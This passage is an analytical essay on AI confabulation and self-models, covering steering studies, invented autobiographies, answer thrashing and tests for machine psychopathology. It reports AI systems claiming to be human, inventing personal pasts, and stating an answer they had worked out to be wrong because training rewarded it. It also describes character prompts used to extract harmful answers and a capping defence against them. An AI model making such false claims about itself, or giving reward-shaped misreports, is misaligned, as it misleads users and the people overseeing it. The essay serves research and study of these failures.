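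*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) develops such a measure for three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers listed 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and leviathan, and wrote five prompts for each. Each model answered the same 240 questions under every prompt, such as what it thinks of people who take credit for others' work, which gave 1,200 answers per role. The researchers kept only the answers that a second model judged to express the role.

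For each role, they averaged the activations at a middle layer over all the words of the remaining answers. They did the same for the model's ordinary behaviour, using neutral prompts such as "Respond as yourself". The Assistant Axis is the difference between the ordinary average and the average over the roles:

$$v=\bar h_{\text{assistant}}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{r=1}^{n}\bar h_{r}$$

Here $\bar h_{r}$ is the average for role $r$, and $n$ is the number of roles that the model fully played. To measure how assistant-like a new reply is, researchers project its activations $h$ onto this direction, $\langle h,v\rangle$. The higher the value, the more the reply resembles the model's ordinary behaviour rather than the average of the other characters.

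One could compute a difference like this for any two sets of answers, so it matters that Lu and colleagues found nearly the same direction with a second method. They looked for the main way the roles differed from each other, without singling out the assistant, and found a scale with evaluators and consultants at one end and bards, ghosts and tricksters at the other. The ordinary assistant sat almost at one end of this scale, but somewhere in the middle of each of the next nine.

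### What the models said when researchers moved them

Lu and colleagues then added multiples of $v$ to the activations while the models answered questions about themselves. They used 50 roles close to the assistant, such as researcher and debugger, because a model given such a role normally still says that it is an AI. The table paraphrases some of Qwen's answers:

| Role and question | Unaltered | Moved away from the assistant | Moved further |
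|---|---|---|---|
| Debugger, asked for its name | Qwen, a large language model | Alex Carter, a software developer with more than ten years' experience | C-17, a coder who prays to the god of the code |
| Economist, asked where it came from | A language model developed in China by Alibaba | Born in São Paulo | "1993", and then advice on how to be free |

Qwen most often took on a human identity, Gemma tended to take names that suited a machine, and Llama did each about equally often. When pushed far enough, Llama and Gemma produced mystical, poetic prose whatever the role.

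Like the debugger, Claudius had a job that a person could hold and had been told it was an AI. The experiment shows that a change in activations can make a model keep the job but lose track of being an AI. It does not show that this happened in the shop, because nobody has published measurements of Claudius's activations and Claude was not among the models tested. The prompts also assigned the roles, so the steering made the models take a suggested identity further rather than create one from nothing.

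*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) identified features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. In an early demonstration, Anthropic turned this feature up and let the public talk to the resulting model, "Golden Gate Claude", for 24 hours. Asked what it imagined it looked like, the model would probably say the bridge. Anthropic stressed that no prompt had told it to pretend. But the model brought up the bridge in reply to almost anything. Asked how to spend ten dollars, for example, it suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Its self-description may therefore have changed only as part of this broader effect.

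### Conversations that cause drift

Models can also move along the axis without anyone editing their activations. Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 exchanges per conversation. The three models stayed close to their ordinary position during coding and writing help but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about whether AI is conscious.

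The content of a user's message explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in the position of the model's next reply. Requests for checklists and technical explanations kept the models near the assistant persona. Emotional disclosures, demands to describe inner experience and complaints that the model was "still hedging" moved them away. The same messages explained only about 10% of the *change* in position from the previous reply. "Drift" is therefore a slightly misleading word, since the model's position depends more on the user's latest message than on where it was before. But a user's messages tend to build on each other, which can move the model steadily away from the assistant persona.

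In one of the invented conversations, for example, the user insisted that Qwen was more than a pattern matcher, and Qwen at first hedged about its awareness. The user kept pushing and mentioned that relatives were worried. By then Qwen's activations were far from those of its assistant persona, and it called the user "a pioneer of the new kind of mind".

Shop work looks more like the topics that kept models in their usual role. Claudius was mostly handling orders and prices, and its customers at Anthropic questioned its claim to be a person only after it had promised to make deliveries wearing a blazer. So these results don't obviously predict the episode.

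It is also possible that Claudius stayed at the assistant end throughout. When Lu and colleagues moved two models that had not yet been trained as assistants towards that end, the models more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. This suggests that the Assistant is largely built from human characters and acquires the detail of being an AI later. Offering to deliver orders in person fits the character of a helpful human shopkeeper. If Claudius claimed to wear a blazer because it was still the Assistant but lacked the detail of being an AI, as Marks and colleagues' explanation implies, its position on the axis might have looked normal.

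### Putting a floor under the assistant

To keep models from moving too far, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value $\tau$ for the projection and raised the activations whenever they fell below it:

$$h\leftarrow h-v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\,0)$$

Suppose that $v$ has length 1 and the minimum is 5. If a reply has a projection of 3, the formula adds $2v$ to raise the projection to 5, but it leaves a projection of 8 unchanged. The researchers set the minimum near the assistant's typical value and applied it to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

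They tested this method, called activation capping, on 1,100 prompts that use a character to extract harmful answers. Harmful answers fell by nearly 60% (Anthropic's summary says roughly 50%), with no overall loss on four tests of knowledge, mathematics, following instructions and emotional intelligence. They chose the setting that did best on these same tests, so the figure may slightly overstate the method's effect. When they replayed the conversation about AI consciousness with capping, Qwen hedged throughout and did not encourage the user's theory.

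The main test counted harmful answers, and no test counted how often capping stopped a model from inventing a birthplace. One example suggests that capping might not always prevent this. When a prompt told Qwen to be a broker of inside information, the capped model still accepted the role but refused the illegal requests or suggested legal alternatives. A model may therefore be able to play someone else while keeping the assistant's standards.

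### Pets, a childhood and a breakup

The steering experiments needed access to the models' activations, but ordinary conversation can also produce an invented past. *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning* (Chen, July 2026) measured how often a reasoning model made up a personal history. In the first test conversations, users relied on the model more and more for support, and it invented almost nothing. When users instead shared a real-life experience and asked the model to respond in kind, it invented a past on about 40% of turns. The invented details included pets, a working-class childhood with a particular mother, and a recent breakup.

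Chen varied the instructions to see where this came from:

| Condition | Share of turns with an invented past |
|---|---|
| Original instructions | 39% |
| Plain assistant instructions | 22% |
| Original instructions plus a rule against claiming a past | 1% |

Adding an unrelated rule made no difference, so the reduction depended on the rule's content and not on having one more rule to follow. The inventions were also about as common in the model's chain of thought (39%) as in its replies (36%). If the model had been lying, one might expect it to note in its reasoning, at least sometimes, that it had no childhood and would need to make one up.

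Chen nevertheless calls the behaviour a deception, because a model has no autobiography and so any personal past it claims must be false. But a false statement is not necessarily deceptive. Confabulation, Chen's other word for it, seems better, though the model may have supplied a story because it took the user to be requesting one. Chen takes the 22% under plain instructions to show that the model was not just complying with a role, but even then the user had asked it to respond in kind, which meant with a story from its own life.

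The rule worked, so the model must have recognised which sentences would claim a past. It could therefore use the fact that it had no past when an instruction raised the subject, just as vision models produced far fewer mirages when told to abstain where appropriate. The model seems to have had the information but not to have used it unless prompted. It is doubtful that the same was true of Claudius, because when employees told it outright that it could not wear clothes, it emailed security.

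Chen also found that a relationship built up over a conversation can be hard to change. Some conversations presented the model as the user's only support, and others kept the relationship distant. After identical neutral messages, the two kinds still differed by about 60 points on a 100-point scale, even when Chen had removed the instructions that set them up. The model's original stance returned when Chen deleted the turns that had disturbed it, but not when the conversation just continued. This is in tension with Lu and colleagues' finding that the latest message matters most, but the two studies measured different things and Chen's models were much smaller.

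### Whether a character has a self-model

A more basic objection is that there was no self-model to disrupt. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) proposes that a chatbot is best described as playing a character, and that any apparent deception or self-awareness belongs to the character and should not be attributed literally to the model. On this view, Claudius was a shopkeeper character that became human during the role-play, and the model did not mistake itself for a person.

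Lampinen, Li and colleagues, including Shanahan, provide some good evidence for this view in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). They trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones using the activations of Gemma 3 27B. They then fed the model prewritten conversations. In one, the model praised the power of chakras and ended up describing itself as a god. The probe's readings reversed for questions about chakras, meaning that the model represented false answers the way it had previously represented true ones. In a scripted argument between two AIs about whether they were conscious, the readings changed back and forth depending on whose turn it was.

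The model's apparent belief reversed with every turn of the argument, which makes it too unstable to count as much of a belief. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. Conversations written by another model had much the same effect as Gemma's own. Science-fiction stories had a much smaller effect, although they were openly fictional. The model narrates the stories but speaks as the character in the conversations.

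The model's answers changed as well. The table gives the percentage of yes-or-no questions it answered correctly:

| Questions about | No conversation | "Opposite day" game | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

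In the "opposite day" game, the user asked for wrong answers and got them on every subject, so the game isn't evidence of a damaged self-model. The chakras conversation had a narrower effect. Accuracy on general facts barely changed, but accuracy on questions such as "Are you a large language model?" fell to 63.3%, where guessing would give 50%. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 30 identity questions, in which case the drop would be about eight answers. Still, the result suggests that a role can change what a model says about being a model without affecting its knowledge of science.

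The role-play view therefore describes these results well, but it is less clear that it removes the self-model. Playing a part normally involves an actor who knows the truth and can stop. Marks and colleagues set out several possibilities for what lies behind the Assistant: an alien agent using it as a mask, another humanlike character playing it, or only a neutral simulator, comparable to an operating system running a program. They don't claim to know which is right.

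If there is an actor who knows that it is software, Claudius's self-model was intact and the objection succeeds. If there is only a simulator, nobody behind the character knows that it is software. The system's only information about its own abilities is then what it attributes to the character, and it uses this to decide whether to promise a delivery. When that information is wrong, customers don't get their orders. The definition used here requires only that a system hold and use information about itself, so a character's profile can count. Someone who thinks a self-model must belong to something more than a character will not be persuaded, but they would still need another name for the failure in the shop.

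Marks and colleagues also mention the possibility that the model simulates a whole story in which the Assistant is just one character. This fits the shop episode rather well. An AI that comes to believe it is human, panics and discovers that somebody tampered with its mind is a familiar plot, and April Fool's Day provided a way to end it. This would explain why the panic and the recovery both happened without any real cause.

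Andon Labs charged Claudius by the hour for physical work, so booking records could help to separate the two views. An agent that only talked like a person could promise to deliver drinks in person and still book a worker to carry them, whereas one that relied on a false self-model would have no reason to book anyone. Anthropic does not report whether Claudius booked a worker. Researchers repeating the experiment could check the bookings and ignore the conversation.

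Researchers could also ask about the agent's abilities in a setting unrelated to the character, such as a maintenance form listing its tools. If the agent filled in the form correctly and then went back to talking about its tie, that would favour role-play, because it would have had the right information all along. If it listed hands on the form, that would favour a disrupted self-model. A correct form would be less conclusive than one listing hands, because the form might have brought out a different character who happens to be right.

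Researchers could replay the shop's records to a fresh copy of the model, with and without the conversation with Sarah. If the copy took itself for a person only when the conversation was included, the cause lay in the context, and the model had probably continued a story already under way. That would support the role-play view of how the episode began. It would be weaker evidence about whether Claudius had a self-model, since an agent that depends on its notes to know what it did yesterday may keep part of its self-model in them.

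## A model that wrote an answer it had worked out to be wrong

Unlike Claudius, which acted on false information about itself, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes described its own mistake correctly during training and still repeated it. The model worked out one answer, wrote a different one, identified that one as wrong, and then wrote it again. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 calls this "answer thrashing".

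### 24 and 48

In the published example, the model was finding the area of a triangle and had reached the equation

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}S=-12$$

Multiplying both sides by −2 gives 24, but the model wrote 48 and put a tick beside it. It then checked the multiplication, got 24, agreed that this was right, and announced a final answer of 48 cm². The transcript, which Anthropic shortened, continues as follows:

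1. The model complained that it kept writing 48 by accident, and wrote 48 again.
2. It apologised for the confusion, gave the answer as 48, and corrected this to 24.
3. It noticed that it had typed 48 once more, wrote "I think a demon has possessed me", and proposed to accept 48 and move on.
4. It settled on 48, said it was kidding, wrote 24, and then wrote that the answer was 48.
5. It announced in capitals that it would type 48 in its reply because its fingers were possessed.

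The reply itself contained the correct working, which ended in S = 24, and then gave the area as 48 cm².

In this transcript, the model wrote 24 only right after a calculation or after retracting a 48. Otherwise it wrote 48, sometimes in the sentence after a complaint about that answer.

### A mistake in the answer key

Anthropic attributes this to a wrong answer key. The program that scored the model's answers gave a higher reward for 48 on this problem. Anthropic concludes that the model had memorised 48 but could still calculate 24, so the two answers competed.

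If the program checked only the final answer, training did not reward the model for changing its arithmetic. A reply that correctly derived 24 and then stated 48, like the one at the end of the transcript, would have earned the higher reward.

Two analyses of the model's activations support this explanation. The researchers traced the written 48 back through the network, as they had traced Haiku's sum, and found a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. They also used an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Given the activations at one word of the problem, it described a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. An oracle can produce a plausible but false description, so the traced feature is probably the better evidence.

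Anthropic doesn't report switching the feature off to see whether the model then answered 24. Another useful test would be to change the problem's numbers so that the right answer was 30. If the model still wrote 48, it would be recognising the problem rather than making a multiplication error.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, revises the explanation. That model also thrashed over things such as variable names in code, where the cause need not have been a wrong answer in an answer key. Anthropic now thinks that memorised sequences in general can cause thrashing. If one name often followed a certain line of code in training, the model may keep writing that name when the program needs another.

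Anthropic estimates that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of Mythos Preview's training transcripts, roughly 70% less often than in Opus 4.6's. Mythos Preview usually gave the right answer eventually, but occasionally returned an empty one. Anthropic did not see thrashing when people tried Opus 4.6 in ordinary use.

Memory may start the loop, but repetition may help sustain it, because language models tend to continue patterns in their context and each 48 adds to the pattern. To separate these causes, researchers could delete the earlier reversals, keep only the problem and the correct calculation, and let the model continue. If it wrote 48 about as often as before, the repetition would matter little.

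A model can also change its answer many times without thrashing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a probability problem for which the model found two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It changed its mind 30 times, repeatedly writing "ARGH", before it chose one. This was indecision, because the model had an argument for each answer, whereas Opus 4.6 never gave an argument for 48. Anthropic tracked how often Opus 5 reversed its answer ten or more times during training. The rate never exceeded 4%, compared with over 10% early in the training of Opus 4.8. These rates do not show whether thrashing became rarer, because they can also include cases of indecision.

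### The seahorse emoji

Outsiders cannot inspect Anthropic's training transcripts, but in 2025 many people produced a similar loop by asking chatbots for the seahorse emoji, which does not exist. Some models replied that it did, printed a tropical fish or a horse, retracted it as wrong, wrote that the real one would follow, and printed another wrong animal.

Theia Vogel's *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* (2025) examined this in the open model Llama 3.3 70B. Vogel used the logit lens to read the model's likely output at each layer. Partway through, the readings included "sea", "horse" and the beginnings of an emoji, so the model seemed to be assembling a seahorse emoji much as it would assemble an emoji that exists. The process failed at the last step, where the network has to choose from a fixed vocabulary.

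At that step, the network gives each piece of text $t$ in its vocabulary a score

$$\text{score}(t)=u_t\cdot h$$

where $h$ is the final list of activations and $u_t$ is a fixed list of numbers for that piece. Imagine that the lists had only three entries, for sea creature, horse and emoji. The model is trying to express (1, 1, 1). A fish emoji, (1, 0, 1), scores 2, and a horse emoji, (0, 1, 1), also scores 2. A seahorse emoji would score 3 and win easily, but it isn't in the vocabulary, so the model prints a fish or a horse. (Real lists have thousands of entries, and a model may need several pieces to print one emoji.)

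The model can read the fish only after printing it. A fish is out of place after "Here is the seahorse emoji:", so a correction is a natural continuation, but a second attempt fails because the entry is still missing. Some models eventually wrote that the emoji did not exist.

In the triangle problem, by contrast, the right output, 24, was available, and Opus 4.6 wrote it several times, but a learned habit kept displacing it. In each case, the network's earlier computation pointed to one output and its last step produced another.

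A newer model may answer the seahorse question correctly and still have this weakness. People wrote so much about the failure that later models could have learned from their training text that no seahorse emoji exists. A better test would use a less famous example of an object with no emoji.

### What the model could have noticed

There is fairly good evidence that two processes conflicted in Opus 4.6, one producing a memorised answer and the other a calculated one. The model's complaints alone do not establish that it detected this conflict. They were accurate, since it kept writing 48 although its own working supported 24. But both numbers were in its context, so the complaints show only that it detected a contradiction in its text, which anyone reading the transcript could also have done.

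Before replying, the model correctly announced that it would type 48 in the reply. After so many 48s, a reader would have predicted the same thing, so the announcement is weaker evidence than it seems.

A model can sometimes use information beyond the text, as when Opus 4.1 rejected words that Lindsey had inserted into its replies. To test whether this happens in thrashing, researchers could let a model calculate the answer to a problem it has not memorised, then insert a wrong number several times. If the model wrote similar complaints, it could have produced those in the triangle problem without access to any inner conflict.

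Anthropic also looked for features related to emotion. The table shows what it found in Opus 4.6:

| Feature | During answer thrashing | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Panic and anxiety | Active | Active in many long chains of thought that express no distress |
| Self-deprecating admission of an error | Active in many cases | Usually responds to slips in speaking or typing |
| Frustration | Active in some cases | Active when the model is stuck on a hard problem |

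Researchers name such features by looking at the passages that activate them most and the words they make more likely. A feature called "panic" is therefore one associated with panicky text. In a transcript full of capitals and "AAGGH", it might reflect the tone of what the model has already written. It might also represent an emotion that the model attributes to the character it is writing, or a state that changes what the model does next. The feature's activation alone does not distinguish these three cases.

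The panic feature is also far from specific to thrashing. Anthropic estimates that it was active in about 0.5% of training episodes, roughly fifteen times its rough estimate of the rate of thrashing. The frustration feature was active when the model, trying to evaluate an integral, arrived at *I* = *I* and wrote that this was amazing. The feature may have responded to the model being stuck, despite the cheerful wording, or "frustration" may be too narrow a name for it.

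Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's activations over 40 examples of thrashing and compared them with patterns for emotion words. The patterns for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high while it thrashed, and returned to normal when it recovered. Those for "safe", "content" and "calm" did the reverse. The rise at the first wrong answer is harder to attribute to angry text, since the outbursts mostly come later. It suggests that the network quickly represented that something had gone wrong, although the wrong word was already in its context.

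Similar patterns appear when the model isn't writing one word in place of another. In one session, a tool that Mythos Preview needed returned nothing, and the model tried 847 times to work around it. The pattern for "frustrated" peaked early, and the one for "desperate" built up gradually. These patterns therefore seem to accompany failure in general. To learn whether they affect behaviour, researchers would have to suppress them during thrashing and see whether the model stopped sooner or gave up more often. This test would not show whether the model felt anything.

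### Actions that feel foreign

People also produce responses they know to be wrong. In the Stroop task, a participant sees the word "red" printed in blue and has to name the ink colour. Reading is so well practised that it interferes, and people sometimes say "red", notice at once, and correct themselves. This is probably the closest human parallel to the competition between 24 and 48, because a trained response displaces the one the task requires. But a person usually gets the colour right on the next attempt, while Opus 4.6 kept failing.

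Some kinds of brain damage, or split-brain surgery, can cause alien hand syndrome, in which one hand may act against its owner's wishes. It might undo a button that the other hand has just fastened. The patient sees what the hand is doing but did not intend it, and some patients speak of the hand as if it had a will of its own.

The transcript's language resembles this, since the model wrote about possessed fingers, but the mechanisms are less alike. Damage has disturbed the patient's control of one hand, whereas nothing in Opus 4.6 was damaged. Both the memorised 48 and the calculated 24 came from a network working as training had shaped it.

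### The demon

The demon could be a confabulation. The model had no access to the training that had taught it to answer 48, and a demon was certainly not the cause. The explanation also had a use, because right after mentioning the demon, the model proposed to accept 48 and move on.

However, people often say "a demon has possessed me" after repeating a silly mistake, and they seldom mean it literally. The model's training text must contain many such jokes from people complaining about their typing. The mention of fingers also suggests that Opus 4.6 was borrowing a human idiom. The MacBook that o3 claimed to have was a similarly human detail, but o3 presented it as fact. Opus 4.6 gave several explanations in quick succession, including an accident, confusion, a demon and possessed fingers, and said at one point that it was kidding. It did not defend any of them, whereas HW stood by the story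 of his marriage when the interviewer contradicted it.

The demon also did little to restore coherence. Because 48 is twice 24, the model could easily have made both numbers right by claiming that S stood for half the triangle's area. That would have been a confabulation much like the story about the chicken shed. Instead, its reply to the user gave both numbers without reconciling them. On this evidence, the demon is better explained as a figure of speech.

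In later interviews, Anthropic asked Opus 4.6 about answer thrashing. One instance said that its computation was "being overridden by something external to its reasoning", and that this might be a truly bad experience if it had experiences. The instance could not remember the triangle problem, because a model keeps no record of its training episodes. Anthropic had also shown a draft of the system card to some of the instances it interviewed. The statement is therefore better read as an interpretation of the behaviour than as a first-hand report. Like the earlier explanation about a demon, it attributes the answer to an outside force. The memorised 48 did bypass the calculation, but it came from the same network that did the multiplication.

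## How to test for confabulation and self-model disruption

When Claude Opus 4.6 blamed a demon for making it write 48, nobody had a copy without the faulty training to compare it with. Most of the machine cases lack such a comparison, which is partly why so many simpler explanations remain possible. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes what researchers would need to show before calling a machine anxious, addicted or helpless. Most of its method also works for confabulation.

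### Three criteria

Suppose a researcher claims that a distressing story made a chatbot anxious. Schulz and Scheuber divide such a claim into three parts, each of which needs its own evidence:

| Criterion | What the researcher must show | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The machine changed because of what happened to it | A difference from an identical copy that did not go through the same thing |
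| Alternatives | Only a process shared with people explains the change | A separate test to rule out each other explanation |
| Correspondence | The process fits one theory of the human condition better than its rivals | An experiment for which the theories predict different results |

A researcher can copy a trained model exactly, give the story to one copy and not the other, and run both many times to average out the random draws. A psychiatrist can compare a patient only with other people or with the patient's own past. The researcher should also check whether the change survives a new conversation with nothing carried over. If it does, it is in the connection weights; otherwise, the text in the context was producing it. Notes that an agent writes for itself, as Claudius did, count as text in this test.

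The alternatives criterion draws on neuropsychology, where a low score on a memory test may reflect poor concentration or deliberate failure. Clinicians therefore add a check, such as a recognition test with two options per question. A score far below chance is hard to get without knowing the answers. For a language model, the most important alternative explanation is that it is continuing a familiar kind of text. Its training text includes clinical questionnaires and accounts of how people feel after an ambush, so the model could produce anxious answers without having anything resembling anxiety.

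Schulz and Scheuber use forecasts to check whether an experiment can distinguish an anxious state from a continuation of the text. At least two models from other developers read the same story and predict how it would change the answers of a person and, separately, of a model. If they correctly predict the direction and size of the change, the experiment cannot make the distinction. The state may still be present in that case, because a model that had it might give the same answers. A wrong forecast doesn't show that the state is present, but it identifies a result worth tracing inside the model.

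A forecasting model cannot read a state that training has put into the weights. For these cases, Schulz and Scheuber propose a "told copy", which is the model from before the training, with the training examples or a description of them in its context. For the triangle problem, researchers could show the earlier model the transcripts in which 48 earned the higher reward. If it also went back and forth between 24 and 48, reading about the reward would be enough to cause thrashing. If it answered 24 without wavering, training had an effect that reading the transcripts did not. The researchers would first have to show that the told copy could use such a description on another task, since a small model might ignore it.

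The correspondence criterion comes from research on animals. Dogs that received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. One theory was that they had learned that their actions made no difference. Another was that passivity is the default response to prolonged shock, and that animals with control learn to suppress it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour, so decades of shock experiments could not distinguish between them. Amat and colleagues then silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats as they turned a wheel to end shocks. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but a day later they were as passive in a new task as rats that had never had control, which only the second theory predicted.

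The coherence and gap-filling theories of confabulation make similar predictions about ordinary conversation. A machine study could separate them by creating some gaps that involve a contradiction and others that do not. The coherence theory would fit better if the model invented explanations mainly when it had two conflicting statements to reconcile, while the gap-filling theory would fit better if it invented them just as often when nothing conflicted.

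### GPT-4's anxiety scores

Schulz and Scheuber tried the forecast on a 2025 study in which Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a twenty-item anxiety questionnaire. GPT-4 scored in the range for low or no anxiety when given only the questionnaire, and in the high range when given a traumatic story first. When a relaxation text followed the story, the score fell between the two. Ben-Zion and colleagues concluded that the relaxation text had worked.

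Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B received the same texts and predicted what a person would score. All three correctly predicted the rise and the fall and their approximate sizes, but not the score in each condition. Each model also answered that it was unfamiliar with the study, but this is a weak check because a model can learn from a paper without being able to describe it.

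Two results did not match the forecasts. In the original study, GPT-4's score fell after it read a vacuum-cleaner manual, used as a neutral text, but the drop did not recur when Schulz and Scheuber repeated the experiment. In their runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell more after the relaxation texts than any model had predicted. They treat this as a reason to examine Claude's internals, not as evidence that it had relaxed.

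They also point to a problem in a similar study by Wekenborg and colleagues, who gave models a mindfulness exercise after making them "sad" or "anxious". The exercise lowered the ratings of models with no induced emotion by more than half, so it was probably changing how the models answered the questions rather than relieving an emotion.

### An audit of 43 studies

Schulz and Scheuber then applied their criteria to 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for a machine or induced a comparable state in one. Eleven fully met the cause criterion and 25 partly met it, often because they used an identical copy but recorded only a questionnaire score. No study of a model trained on text used a forecast or a told copy, so none ruled out extrapolation from that text by either test. In 13 studies, the published data supported an alternative explanation.

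Nine studies avoided the problem by design. Some used agents that learn by trial and error, as animals do, and were never trained on text. Others changed a model's weights or activations while keeping its input the same, so the input could not explain any difference in the results. Concept injection has this advantage too.

Only three studies compared a named psychiatric theory with its rivals, and none got a conclusive result. One was Schulz's own, which is to the paper's credit. But the audit has weaknesses. Claude Opus 5.5 rated the studies using the researchers' rules, and GPT-6 Astra rated them independently. The two models put 41 of the 43 studies in the same overall class, but no person checked their ratings. The models also agreed less often on the alternatives criterion, which is the basis of the paper's main complaint.

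The forecast has a different meaning in a test for confabulation. Extrapolation from text is an alternative to anxiety as an explanation of GPT-4's scores, but it may be how a model fills a gap in what it knows about itself. A forecasting model is like Nisbett and Wilson's onlooker, who can guess why a shopper chose the stockings without having made the choice. If it predicts the reason that another model gives, this supports the idea that the reason came from common knowledge. The full criteria apply only to the stronger claim that a model confabulates through the same process as a patient, such as a failure to check its memories.

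### Symptoms and diagnoses

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) make a claim of this stronger kind in *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*. They start from a theory that mental disorders are networks of symptoms that sustain each other. For example, guilt can cause low mood, which causes hopelessness, which increases the guilt. They identified activation patterns for twelve symptoms of depression and mania in twelve open models, and tested whether these patterns also sustained each other.

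In the main experiment, a model answered 30 questions about its symptoms in each of 50 rounds. For each question, it could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one. The researchers amplified one symptom pattern for 25 rounds and then stopped. Related symptoms had become active by then, and many stayed active afterward. Depression symptoms tended to spread to other depression symptoms, and mania symptoms to other mania symptoms.

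Once the amplification stopped, only the text carried the symptoms from one round to the next, so an ordinary copy of the model given the same 29 gloomy answers would have been in the same position. Lee and colleagues interpret the persistence of the symptoms as a self-sustaining cycle, but it shows what the model writes after reading such answers, and a forecasting model could probably have predicted it. In reply to a similar objection, they say that pattern matching is compatible with their theory because the patterns may reproduce how symptoms affect each other in people. That is possible, but the experiment did not compare their theory with a rival theory of depression that predicted a different result.

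They think another result is harder to explain as the model merely keeping its text coherent. An instruction to respond normally worked less well when a prompt activated several symptoms than when it activated only one. They argue that a model that was only maintaining coherence would have resisted the instruction more with a single symptom, because a text about one symptom is more coherent. But it is not obvious that such a text is more coherent. Guilt, low mood and worthlessness appear together in many descriptions of depression, so a text that contains all three may be a more familiar pattern for the model to continue.

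*Psychopathia Machinalis* (2025) makes a weaker claim. It catalogues 32 machine dysfunctions with mock-Latin names and presents them as analogies to human disorders, not as mental illnesses. Several resemble the cases of confabulation and disrupted self-models. "Falsified Introspection" covers misleading accounts of a model's own reasoning, such as Haiku's claim to have carried the 1. "Hallucination of Origin" covers invented autobiographies, such as the childhood and pets in Chen's experiment.

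A shared vocabulary can help people report incidents, but it doesn't establish what caused them. Answer thrashing could be labelled "Obsessive-Computational Disorder", in which a system gets stuck in repetitive reasoning, or "Operational Dissociation Syndrome", in which conflicting parts of a system produce contradictory outputs. These labels suggest different causes, and only tests such as switching off the "say 48" feature would help to choose between them. The catalogue's term "Synthetic Confabulation" is very broad, covering any plausible falsehood that people would usually call a hallucination.

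### Kopelman's types as measurements

*The Character of Confabulation* (2026) turns Kopelman's distinction between spontaneous and provoked confabulation into three measurements. The model's uncertainty about each next word is a proxy for how confidently it answers. An elaboration ratio measures how much story the model adds to its answer. The gap between the model's stated and actual confidence is a proxy for its failure to monitor itself.

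The study applied these measures to 200 answers to trivia questions from a small version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion connection weights. When the model could reason before answering, it attempted every question. Its accuracy was 17%, while 29% of its answers were spontaneous confabulations and 37% were provoked ones, for a total of 66%. Without reasoning, it refused 69% of the questions and its accuracy was 3%. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would show that reasoning improved the model's performance, but not that the model had shifted from refusing to confabulating.

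The sorting matched human labels fairly well on 50 examples (agreement of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But this doesn't show that the labels match Kopelman's types. His spontaneous confabulators volunteered their stories, while every answer in this study responded to a question. Schnider's stricter test was whether patients acted on their stories, and a trivia quiz gives a model nothing to act on. The questions also test general knowledge, on which C made no more confabulation errors than healthy people. The measures would be more informative if researchers applied them to a model's accounts of its own past actions.

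Length and vivid detail are also poor signs that a chatbot's answer is false. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*, scored replies from 0 to 1 for how much they resembled a story. In a set of ChatGPT conversations, invented replies averaged 0.655 and true ones 0.638, a tiny difference compared with the variation within each group. The difference was larger in another set, 0.620 against 0.518, but people had written those replies.

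### Ten answers to one question

Another measure involves asking the model the same question several times. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) defines confabulations as answers that are wrong and arbitrary, meaning they can change with the random sampling of each word. Later work still uses this definition, for instance *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026).

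Their method groups the answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. If $p_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_c p_c\log_2 p_c$$

It is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and rises as they diverge. Imagine asking three models ten times each how they checked that a number was prime, when none of them had checked it:

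| Model | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five describe running Python, three dividing by hand, two consulting a table | 1.49 bits |
| B | Ten describe running Python | 0 |
| C | Ten admit that there was no check | 0 |

For model A, the sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32, or about 1.49. This high score correctly indicates that its explanation is arbitrary. But model B gives an equally false explanation and gets the same score as model C, whose explanation is true. If a model has learned one standard explanation in training, such as carrying the 1, asking again will only produce the same answer. The test would also miss HW's false claim that he had been married for four months if he repeated it in every interview.

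Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not detect consistent errors, including those learned from training data and lies told to obtain a reward. It works reasonably well for factual questions. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, a randomly chosen wrong answer had on average about a 79% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen right one, compared with 69% for a version that ignored meaning. Those models are now old. Minor differences in detail can also produce a high score. In one example, the method wrongly flagged a correct answer because it treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers.

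Asking a model to explain itself repeatedly is most useful for showing that there is no settled fact behind its answers, as in Shkolnikov's number game. Agreement between the answers shows only that the model has a stable way of responding.

### Before the first word

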